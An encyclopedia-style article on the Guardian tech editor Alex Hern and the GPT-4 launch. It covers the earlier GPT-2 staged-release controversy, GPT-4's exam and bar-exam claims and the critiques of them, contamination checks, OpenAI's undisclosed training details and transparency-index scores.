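# Alex Hern and the Guardian's coverage of the GPT-4 launch, March 2023

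## Alex Hern, OpenAI and the release of GPT-4

Alex Hern was UK technology editor of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. It accepts text and images and produces text. In February 2019, OpenAI had been involved in a public quarrel over how newspapers reported on an earlier model, GPT-2, and how far the company had shaped their stories. The Guardian had tried out GPT-2 itself.

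### Hern's career

Hern covered technology at the Guardian for eleven years, according to SXSW London's *Alex Hern*. He had previously worked for the New Statesman, a political weekly. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, describes him as a former economics reporter and lists malware, privacy on social media, virtual reality and artificial intelligence among his subjects. Roush's notice is dated 3 September 2024, and InPublishing's *Guardian launches flagship technology newsletter TechScape* (2021) already called him UK technology editor, so he held the post when GPT-4 launched in March 2023.

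Hern's weekly newsletter, TechScape, covered AI from the start. According to Newsworks, which promotes British newspapers, the first edition, on 13 July 2021, was about a controversial AI tool that might point to the future of work or be a cover for intellectual property theft. Hern had earlier covered the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the WannaCry ransomware attack, and had tried lighter experiments such as making his own cryptocurrency. He is now AI writer at The Economist and has appeared on its science podcast, in an episode on "world models" whose other guests included the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

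### From next-word prediction to GPT-4

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, gave the usual recipe on his blog *Approximately Correct*: take the probability of each word given all the words before it, and multiply these together. For a text of *n* words,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the probability of each possible next word, so that the words that come next in the training text become more probable. To write, the model uses the text so far to calculate these probabilities, chooses a next word according to them, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

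Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, so a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, as fluently as a correct one. The training text doesn't show which statements are true either. In its launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI said the training data included right and wrong solutions to maths problems, sound and weak reasoning, and statements that contradict each other.

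A model with only this training is also awkward to talk to, because it continues text and has no tendency to answer questions. OpenAI (2022) explained how it dealt with this in ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology familiar. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that the hallucination problem remained unsolved, because there is no "source of truth" during this stage of training and a model trained to be more cautious declines questions it could have answered correctly.

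OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and released the chatbot as a free research preview later that year. GPT-4 came out of the same programme. Over two years, OpenAI had rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It described GPT-3.5 as the first "test run" of the new system. The company later spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour. OpenAI believed that most of the model's abilities came from the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict the next word. Human feedback steered the model but did not improve its exam results and could even lower them. The company acknowledged that users might barely notice the improvement over GPT-3.5 in casual conversation, despite the gap in test results.

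### Who could use it

Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, published by the business magazine Fortune on launch day, that ordinary users had to pay for access through ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription. Usage was capped, and OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained". It hoped to offer some free queries "at some point".

Software developers joined a waiting list for the API, which lets other programs send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI charged three cents per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and six cents per thousand tokens of output. A prompt of 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of the standard version, cost 24 cents before any output. A version with room for about 50 pages of text cost twice as much per token and went to fewer people. Researchers studying AI's effects on society could apply for a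 subsidy. Image input, the most visible new feature, was not open to the public, and OpenAI was preparing it with a single partner. Guzman named the payments company Stripe, the teaching site Khan Academy and the language app Duolingo among the businesses building GPT-4 into their products.

Some people had been using GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* carried a statement from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that anyone who had tried its new preview in the previous six weeks had already had "an early look" at the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the model, and Guzman quoted his remark that it "still seems more impressive on first use" than after more time with it.

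This section draws on none of Hern's articles from March 2023, so it cannot describe how he presented GPT-4, whom he quoted or how much weight he gave to the risks. The Guardian's launch-day story was not accessible, and there was no specific search for his other articles from that month.

### GPT-2 and the press

More information is available for February 2019, though it is second-hand. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, drawn from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and it could write coherent passages of a page or more.

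OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the parameter values, learned in training, that others would need to run it). It said it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months.

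The Guardian was one of the outlets that tried GPT-2. According to BetaNews' *Fake news*, the newspaper gave the model the first line of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got back a plausible continuation. Given the start of a news story, the model continued it with invented quotations from politicians. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* quotes one line of the Guardian's report, which said OpenAI was "breaking from its normal practice" of full publication to allow more time for discussing the consequences. Both accounts credit the newspaper but don't name Hern or any other reporter. Hern was covering technology there at the time, but the accounts don't show which parts of the report were his work.

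Judging by that single line, the Guardian reported OpenAI's reasoning more or less as OpenAI had given it. The Week was looser, opening with the claim that the program had been "deemed too dangerous for public consumption". The Orwell test is harder to judge. It showed GPT-2 on a good attempt, but OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, and could do poorly on technical ones. Neither account records how many attempts the Guardian made.

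Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing concerned with human language, were mostly unimpressed. Howard (2019) summed up their case the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They argued that the model was nothing special and did not belong in the news, and that OpenAI's only reason for keeping it secret was to generate hype.

The first complaint looks the weaker of the two. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that the work contained no new algorithm. But he had built dialogue systems himself, and recalled searching their output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. OpenAI's showpiece, a coherent news story about English-speaking unicorns, shocked him. A reader with no interest in algorithms could reasonably find that progress newsworthy. On hype, Lowe acknowledged that outsiders could not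 know OpenAI's motives. He was inclined to trust the company because he had interned there in 2017 and knew some of the people involved, which is a reason to discount his view a little.

The complaint about publicity was better founded. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The email combined news of one model with a general argument about whether labs should release such models. On 14 February, many articles appeared about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's actual position was milder. It did not know that GPT-2 was dangerous, but it was not certain that the model was safe. The Next Web thought that the coverage had come to focus on the decision to withhold the model, and it blamed both OpenAI and the press. It acknowledged that most of the reporting was "quite deep" and said the problem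 was the headlines.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected because a few journalists had access to the full version of the model before release and academic researchers did not. As a result, no independent expert could tell readers how advanced it was. OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points on the dangers, well short of a risk assessment. EFF also rejected the company's use of the term "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it, but here there was no maker to notify and no fix to wait for.

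One of the headlines EFF cited, "Brace for the robot apocalypse," came from the Guardian. Lipton attributes that article to Hannah Jane Parkinson, so it should not count as evidence of how Hern wrote about AI. Lipton gives a commercial explanation for the uproar, which is that journalists under pressure to produce more stories find a steady supply in the blogs of famous labs, and this lets the labs set the narrative.

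Researchers were more divided than the angrier posts suggested. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported both accusations of a "media stunt" and praise from Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, who called the decision "amazingly responsible". Howard told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it badly.

Later interviews suggest that OpenAI's fear was real and that publicity was not an afterthought. Shevlane interviewed a senior OpenAI employee, given the pseudonym Cameron, for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI labs share their work. Cameron remembered people urging the company not to release GPT-2 before the American midterm elections of November 2018, months before any journalist saw it. He also said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, a way to change publication habits before more powerful models arrived. In January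 2019 a Google team mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related system, and Cameron recalled the reaction at OpenAI: "We should try and frame this." In the study of news, framing means choosing what a story puts first, whom it quotes and what it treats as the issue. Cameron remembered describing GPT-2 as "deep fakes for text", and BetaNews used nearly the same phrase in its headline. These are the recollections of an insider with a reputation to protect, but the remark about framing does not flatter the company.

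### The staged release and what followed

In May 2019 OpenAI named its policy "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watching what happened after each. The model released in February was about 8% of full size. In May OpenAI released a version about a quarter of full size and gave the larger ones to selected partners to study.

OpenAI published its promised six-month review in August and released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. It said more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2. In research by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a propagandist would work, so the 72% figure does not describe the model's raw output. Automatic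 detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion still split. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI as a member, called the exercise "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt GPT-2 with a fellow student at Brown University, argued that secrecy hindered research on countermeasures more than it hindered copying. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had released its own model in stages, approved of the caution but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

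OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" but granting that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In the Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. The Brown students had put their copy online in August, and the software company Salesforce had published a slightly larger model in September. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models had also contributed to the decision.

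## The abilities OpenAI claimed for GPT-4

OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-4 mainly with test scores. Its launch post claimed "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests, but acknowledged that the model was less capable than people in many real situations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the details. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and compared the results mainly with GPT-3.5's.

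### Images and longer prompts

GPT-4 could take prompts that mixed text with photographs, diagrams or screenshots. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user showed it pictures of a phone charging cable disguised as a VGA connector, the bulky blue plug used by old computer monitors, and asked what was funny. GPT-4 described each picture and explained the joke. OpenAI picked this example, which shows what the model could do but not how often it would succeed.

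The exam results are a better guide, because OpenAI ran GPT-4 with and without image input. The difference was usually small. One of the largest gains was on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, where images raised the score from 157 to 163 out of 170, or from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored lower with images (30 out of 150) than without them (36). The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. For written answers, OpenAI's staff described the diagrams in words instead of giving the model the images.

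OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4 could take longer prompts, with room for 8,192 tokens in the standard version and 32,768 in the larger one. These figures measure how much text fits, and a model can accept 50 pages without making good use of them. OpenAI said it was "still improving model quality for long context" and asked developers for feedback.

### School exams and standard benchmarks

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official exam papers where it could, and otherwise on practice exams it bought. Before each multiple-choice question, it showed the model sample questions with worked explanations. It usually adjusted its method on one exam, then ran the model once on a second exam for the final score. Paid graders with relevant experience marked the formal essays, and OpenAI took most percentiles from published score distributions.

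The list included 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary school pupils take for university credit. The exams are scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in nine, including biology, psychology and statistics, and a 4 in four others. It got a 2 in both English language and English literature, the same as GPT-3.5. Its literature score put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

A general difficulty with essays doesn't explain those two results, because GPT-4 earned 95% of the marks on the written part of US history. It earned 39% on the written part of English literature, though it answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions in that subject correctly. The gap between the two written scores may be because history essays reward factual knowledge more than literature essays do. GPT-4 also did badly at competitive programming. Its rating on Codeforces, a site that hosts coding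 contests, was below the 5th percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode.

OpenAI also used benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%. OpenAI machine-translated the questions into 26 languages, and GPT-4 beat the best earlier English result in 24 of them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but OpenAI had added some of that benchmark's practice problems to GPT-4's training data and warned readers to take this into account. A specialised system still scored higher than GPT-4 on one reading test, DROP. In a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts from users, people preferred GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time.

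### The bar exam

The best-known claim was that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Outside collaborators ran the test: Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito of Stanford's CodeX centre, with Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao of the legal software company Casetext. They used the Uniform Bar Exam, which has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical writing tasks. The multiple-choice and written parts each count for half of the 400 points. OpenAI reported 298 points for GPT-4 and 213 for GPT-3.5.

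The testers were a little more cautious about the ranking. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 scored 297 in their test, approaching the 90th percentile. But Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*.

The exam's organisers publish no official percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for OpenAI's figure in the company's technical report, so a reporter on launch day could not have checked it there. The testers' draft paper mentioned only a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that an Illinois chart for February 2019 put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile, but that using a February sitting made GPT-4 look better, because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July and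 score much lower than first-time candidates. A chart for July put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average was 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essays to match, so he took 287.6 as the average total. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its spread from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

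σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard bell curve where the proportion below it equals the share of candidates who failed. His results imply a standard deviation σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 was therefore only about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

By the same estimates, about 31 in every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and the other 69 pass. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or about 45%. Martínez gives 48% in his abstract but 45% in his detailed results.

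| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice questions 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The written score was harder to trust. The testers had compared GPT-4's essays with good sample answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown, and the testers did not report using the official marking guide. They were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, and at first they did not mark the essays blind.

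His other experiment showed how much GPT-4's score depends on the prompt. The model got 70.9% of the questions right when it was simply asked to answer each one, and 79.5% when it was given sample questions and a more carefully designed prompt. Among July candidates, those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

The original testers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of AI and the multiple-choice questions, cited his lower figures as a reason for more systematic testing. His estimates depend on assumptions about the spread of scores, but the objection to using February candidates holds without them. "Top 10%" was misleading for anyone who took it to mean the top 10% of a typical group of candidates, let alone of practising lawyers. GPT-4 still improved on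 GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, and he called the leap impressive.

### How often GPT-4 was wrong

OpenAI said GPT-4 scored "40% higher" than its latest GPT-3.5 model on internal tests of factual accuracy. It designed the questions, which covered nine categories, to provoke mistakes. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a person's ideal answer. On its product page, OpenAI described the result more loosely, saying GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual responses".

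A relative gain says little about how often a model is wrong unless the starting point is known. The same 40% could describe any of these models:

| GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 70% | 98% | 2% |

The technical report gives the gain as 19 percentage points, which is enough to estimate the actual accuracy figures. If this is the same result as the 40% improvement, and GPT-3.5's accuracy was *a*, then 1.4*a* = *a* + 19, and *a* is 47.5%. GPT-4's accuracy would then be about 66.5%, so it got roughly one question in three wrong. People's everyday questions are not usually designed to mislead a model, so this is not GPT-4's error rate in ordinary use, which OpenAI did not publish with these results.

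The system card, OpenAI's document on the model's risks and safeguards, distinguished two kinds of hallucination. In the open-domain kind, the model states something false about the world. In the closed-domain kind, it is told to use only a given text but adds something that isn't there, such as an invented detail in a summary. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. OpenAI used both human judgements of the answers and GPT-4's own to measure closed-domain hallucinations.

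The one absolute figure comes from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark that mixes true statements with false ones that sound likely. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's accuracy was around 60%, up from 30% for an earlier version. One question asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer was Perkins.

Human feedback accounted for most of the improvement on TruthfulQA, but it also made GPT-4's confidence much less reliable. Before this stage, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. OpenAI warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models improved, because people who got correct answers on familiar subjects would trust the model on unfamiliar ones.

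### Exams as evidence

OpenAI used exams to test how well GPT-4 understood and wrote language in complex situations. Exams have hard questions, an established marking scheme and human scores for comparison. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams.

Critics had two objections. The first was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, so that the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of claims about AI, cited a test by the programmer Horace He in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The newsletter ran its own test and found that GPT-4's success stopped abruptly at problems from September 2021, the month when most of its training data ended. OpenAI had used recent problems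 for its published Codeforces rating, so memorisation did not inflate that score. But the newsletter was concerned that memorisation could have affected results on other exams, where the questions had no dates that would reveal it.

OpenAI had checked for contamination, meaning exam questions that also appeared in GPT-4's training data. It took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for an exact match. It then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores. On the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, 39% of the questions matched, but GPT-4 did better on the others, answering 84% correctly against 64% of the matching ones. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did worse on the others, with 60% against 76%. OpenAI found that such differences were small on most exams and as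 often positive as negative, and concluded that contamination had little effect.

This check would miss an old question with new names and numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in the text could hide a match. Its figures are good evidence that exact copies did not produce the high scores, but much weaker evidence about close variants. Outsiders could not check for these themselves because OpenAI had not released its training data.

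The bar exam looks less exposed to contamination than most. An appendix to the technical report lists it with 0% contamination, though *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, said that OpenAI's documents did not mention a check and argued that GPT-4 must be assumed to have seen all earlier bar questions. Martínez describes the questions in the multiple-choice half as official ones that the exam's organisers had already released, so AI Snake Oil was wrong, at least about that half, to suppose that the testers had used a fresh exam. The ABA Journal says that the model took the July 2022 exam, which was held after the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data.

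The second objection would apply even to a test that no model had ever seen. Examiners rely on the fact that a person who can answer questions about contract law can probably do other things that a lawyer needs to do. AI Snake Oil argued that this doesn't hold for a language model, which has read so many similar questions that it can answer them with much shallower reasoning. Bar exams also emphasise knowledge of the subject over practical skill, which favours a system trained on vast amounts of text. Martínez made the related point that GPT-4 was in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, whose full title called for an end to testing models as if they were human, later cited GPT-4's list of exams.

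This objection weakens the comparison with people more than the comparison with GPT-3.5. Both models had read far more than any candidate, so a rise from 213 to 298 on the same exam is evidence of real progress, even if neither score shows how either model would perform in a law office. AI Snake Oil called for studies of professionals using AI tools at work, which would have measured that performance more directly.

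### GPT-4's retirement

According to a notice quoted in *Sunsetting GPT-4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-4o would fully replace GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025. Developers kept access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of withdrawn models, shows that the company shut down the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the remaining version of GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October. Batista (2026) reports in *Fim de uma era* that this second shutdown went ahead. Researchers can no longer repeat the launch tests through OpenAI's standard service, so any new argument about the bar essays or contamination has to rely on results saved at the time.

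OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. Like its predecessor before it, GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) set its removal for 13 February, and its last versions are due to be withdrawn from the developer service on 14 January 2027.

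## What OpenAI did not disclose

Outsiders could not search GPT-4's training data for exam questions because OpenAI kept that data secret. In a short section on scope near the front of the technical report, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual design for large language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It said it was withholding further details of the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, the dataset's construction and the training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

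OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model but published its size and explained where the training text came from. It sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing those details. Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, quoted the passage on launch day in a Twitter thread that went viral, so Hern or any other reporter could have known about the omission that day. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that many researchers were frustrated by the secrecy.

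### What the missing details would show

Knowing GPT-4's size, or number of parameters, would help outsiders work out how much of its improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …* that Jakub Pachocki, who worked on the model, said greater size and more training data seemed to be part of the reason for its improved accuracy. Nobody outside OpenAI could test that without knowing both the model's size and the amount of training data.

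Anyone who knew the number and type of chips and the training time could roughly estimate the cost, energy use and carbon emissions. Sasha Luccioni, a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that OpenAI had left out the environmental impact and the hours human evaluators had worked.

The dataset matters most to people deciding whether to use the model. A description would show which languages, subjects and points of view the dataset covered well or badly. It would also help people find out whether OpenAI had used their writing or personal information, and let researchers look for reworded exam questions that OpenAI's contamination check would miss.

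A rival would need to know the training method to copy GPT-4, and a scientist would need it to learn why the model worked. OpenAI's staff gave a few hints. Ryan Lowe, who had written about GPT-2 as an outsider and now co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had added examples of accurate question-answering, conversations GPT-4 had generated, and feedback from ChatGPT users. He didn't say how much of each. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, was asked how the company had reduced hallucinations and replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate."

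### What OpenAI published

The technical report was more forthcoming about how OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. A training run this large was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. It trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It then fitted a curve to the results:

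L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. OpenAI fitted the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of the small models. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the loss falls towards *c* but never below it. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and tested it on its own code that was not in the training data. The curve predicted the final loss accurately.

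Loss says little about which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Here it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and a similar formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E is an average over the problems, and α and *k* are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

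These results are substantial, and OpenAI argued that predicting a model's abilities before training it was important for safety. But outsiders could not reproduce the results. The charts give each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse.

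OpenAI released Evals, its software for running benchmarks, so that other people could test models. It also admitted that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out of its results. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. That credit is fair for OpenAI's reporting on how the model behaved, but not for its reporting on how it built the model.

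### Competition and safety

The report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, without ranking them. The next day, Sutskever told Vincent of The Verge, a technology news site, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He ranked the two reasons the same way in a separate interview with Kahn. Someone who read only the technical report would probably have given safety more weight than Sutskever did.

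Sutskever expected this to change. He argued that it would at some point be easy to do great harm with such models, and that it made sense to disclose less as they became more capable. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. Of that approach, Sutskever now said, "Flat out, we were wrong."

Most of his argument was about open-sourcing, which would let anyone run or modify a model. Many of the critics were asking for much less. A list of data sources or an energy figure would help an attacker very little, while a detailed training recipe could help a capable group build a similar model without the safeguards. The safety argument is therefore reasonable for the training method but weak for several of the other details, while the competitive argument applies to nearly everything OpenAI withheld.

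Publishing methods can also speed up a race between companies. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and a critic of OpenAI, told VentureBeat that companies such as Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's results because they "knew what the recipe was". He thought the time needed to copy each new product was getting shorter. If he was right, a full description of GPT-4 would have helped more companies match it sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. But secrecy may not delay them for long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that models anyone can download now trail the closed ones by about four months. No one can know how small the gap would be if the leading companies published their methods.

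Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the concentration of power. She told Vincent that individual companies should not be making these decisions, and wanted independent third parties to examine the risks of particular models and whether to release them. OpenAI's narrower plan was to give more technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

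### The critics

Schmidt's main concern was bias. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), a repost of his thread, he argued that training data shapes what a model produces, so people need to know about the data to decide where not to use the model. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had no experience of snowy climates. Testing GPT-4's answers could reveal some of its weaknesses, but testers who don't know what is missing from the data have to guess where to look.

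Schmidt also thought OpenAI's record gave little reason to trust it. The company had used GPT-2's collection of Reddit-approved pages as a standard for filtering the much larger body of web text behind GPT-3. Nomic had mapped an open recreation of the GPT-2 collection, and Schmidt said it was very easy to find awful material in it. He admitted he had no idea whether OpenAI had since filtered such material out. His examples show only that outsiders had no way to find out whether GPT-4's data was bad.

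Falcon objected to the form of the report. He accepted that a company could protect its product, and said he would be skeptical of an ordinary marketing claim. But OpenAI had published 98 pages that looked like academic work, with benchmark results that nobody could validate, and he called this "masquerading as research". He had come from Meta's AI laboratory, which published much of its work. His own company's business was open-source software, and he said it didn't compete with OpenAI.

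His claim about validation was too strong. Anyone with access could put public test questions to GPT-4, and Martínez later reran the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. But OpenAI had run most of the standard benchmarks on the model before it was trained on human feedback, not on the version it sold, and a rerun can't show whether a model has seen the questions before. Luccioni told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, dismissed the safety argument because anyone else with the resources could do what OpenAI had done, and he thought the company was protecting its place in the market.

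Thirteen researchers, many of them in medicine, later gave the report a journal-style peer review. In *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) praised the system card but worried that the lack of clarity about training could hide biases and interests built into the model.

Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also wanted secrecy because it made the company harder to sue. Artists were already suing Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its training images came from a public dataset, so people could check whether their own work was there, but authors couldn't do the same for GPT-4. When Vincent asked whether legal risk was a reason for withholding the data, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether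 OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence doesn't establish that it did, but OpenAI had a financial incentive to say nothing. Anthropic later settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.

### GPT-4 in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) lists GPT-4's scores from the May 2024 edition. GPT-4 received two of the ten points for training data, one for describing how the data was curated and one for describing how harmful content was filtered out. It received one of the seven points for computing, because OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the owner of the hardware. The scorers justified eleven of the zeros in these two areas by citing OpenAI's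 sentence refusing to give further details.

The points that OpenAI missed did not require it to hand over the data or a working recipe:

| Subject | Enough to earn the point | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data size | One significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Data sources | Named websites, databases or suppliers | Public and licensed data, with no names |
| Copyright | The status of identifiable parts of the data | Nothing |
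| Training compute | Total operations, to one significant figure | Nothing |
| Hardware | Number and type of chips | Neither |
| Energy | Total used, to one significant figure | Nothing |

OpenAI's total that year was 49 out of 100, nine points below the average. Its score fell to 35 in the 2025 edition, which assessed a later model, o3. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average across companies also fell, from 58 to about 41. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because 55 of the 100 were new and only nine stayed the same.

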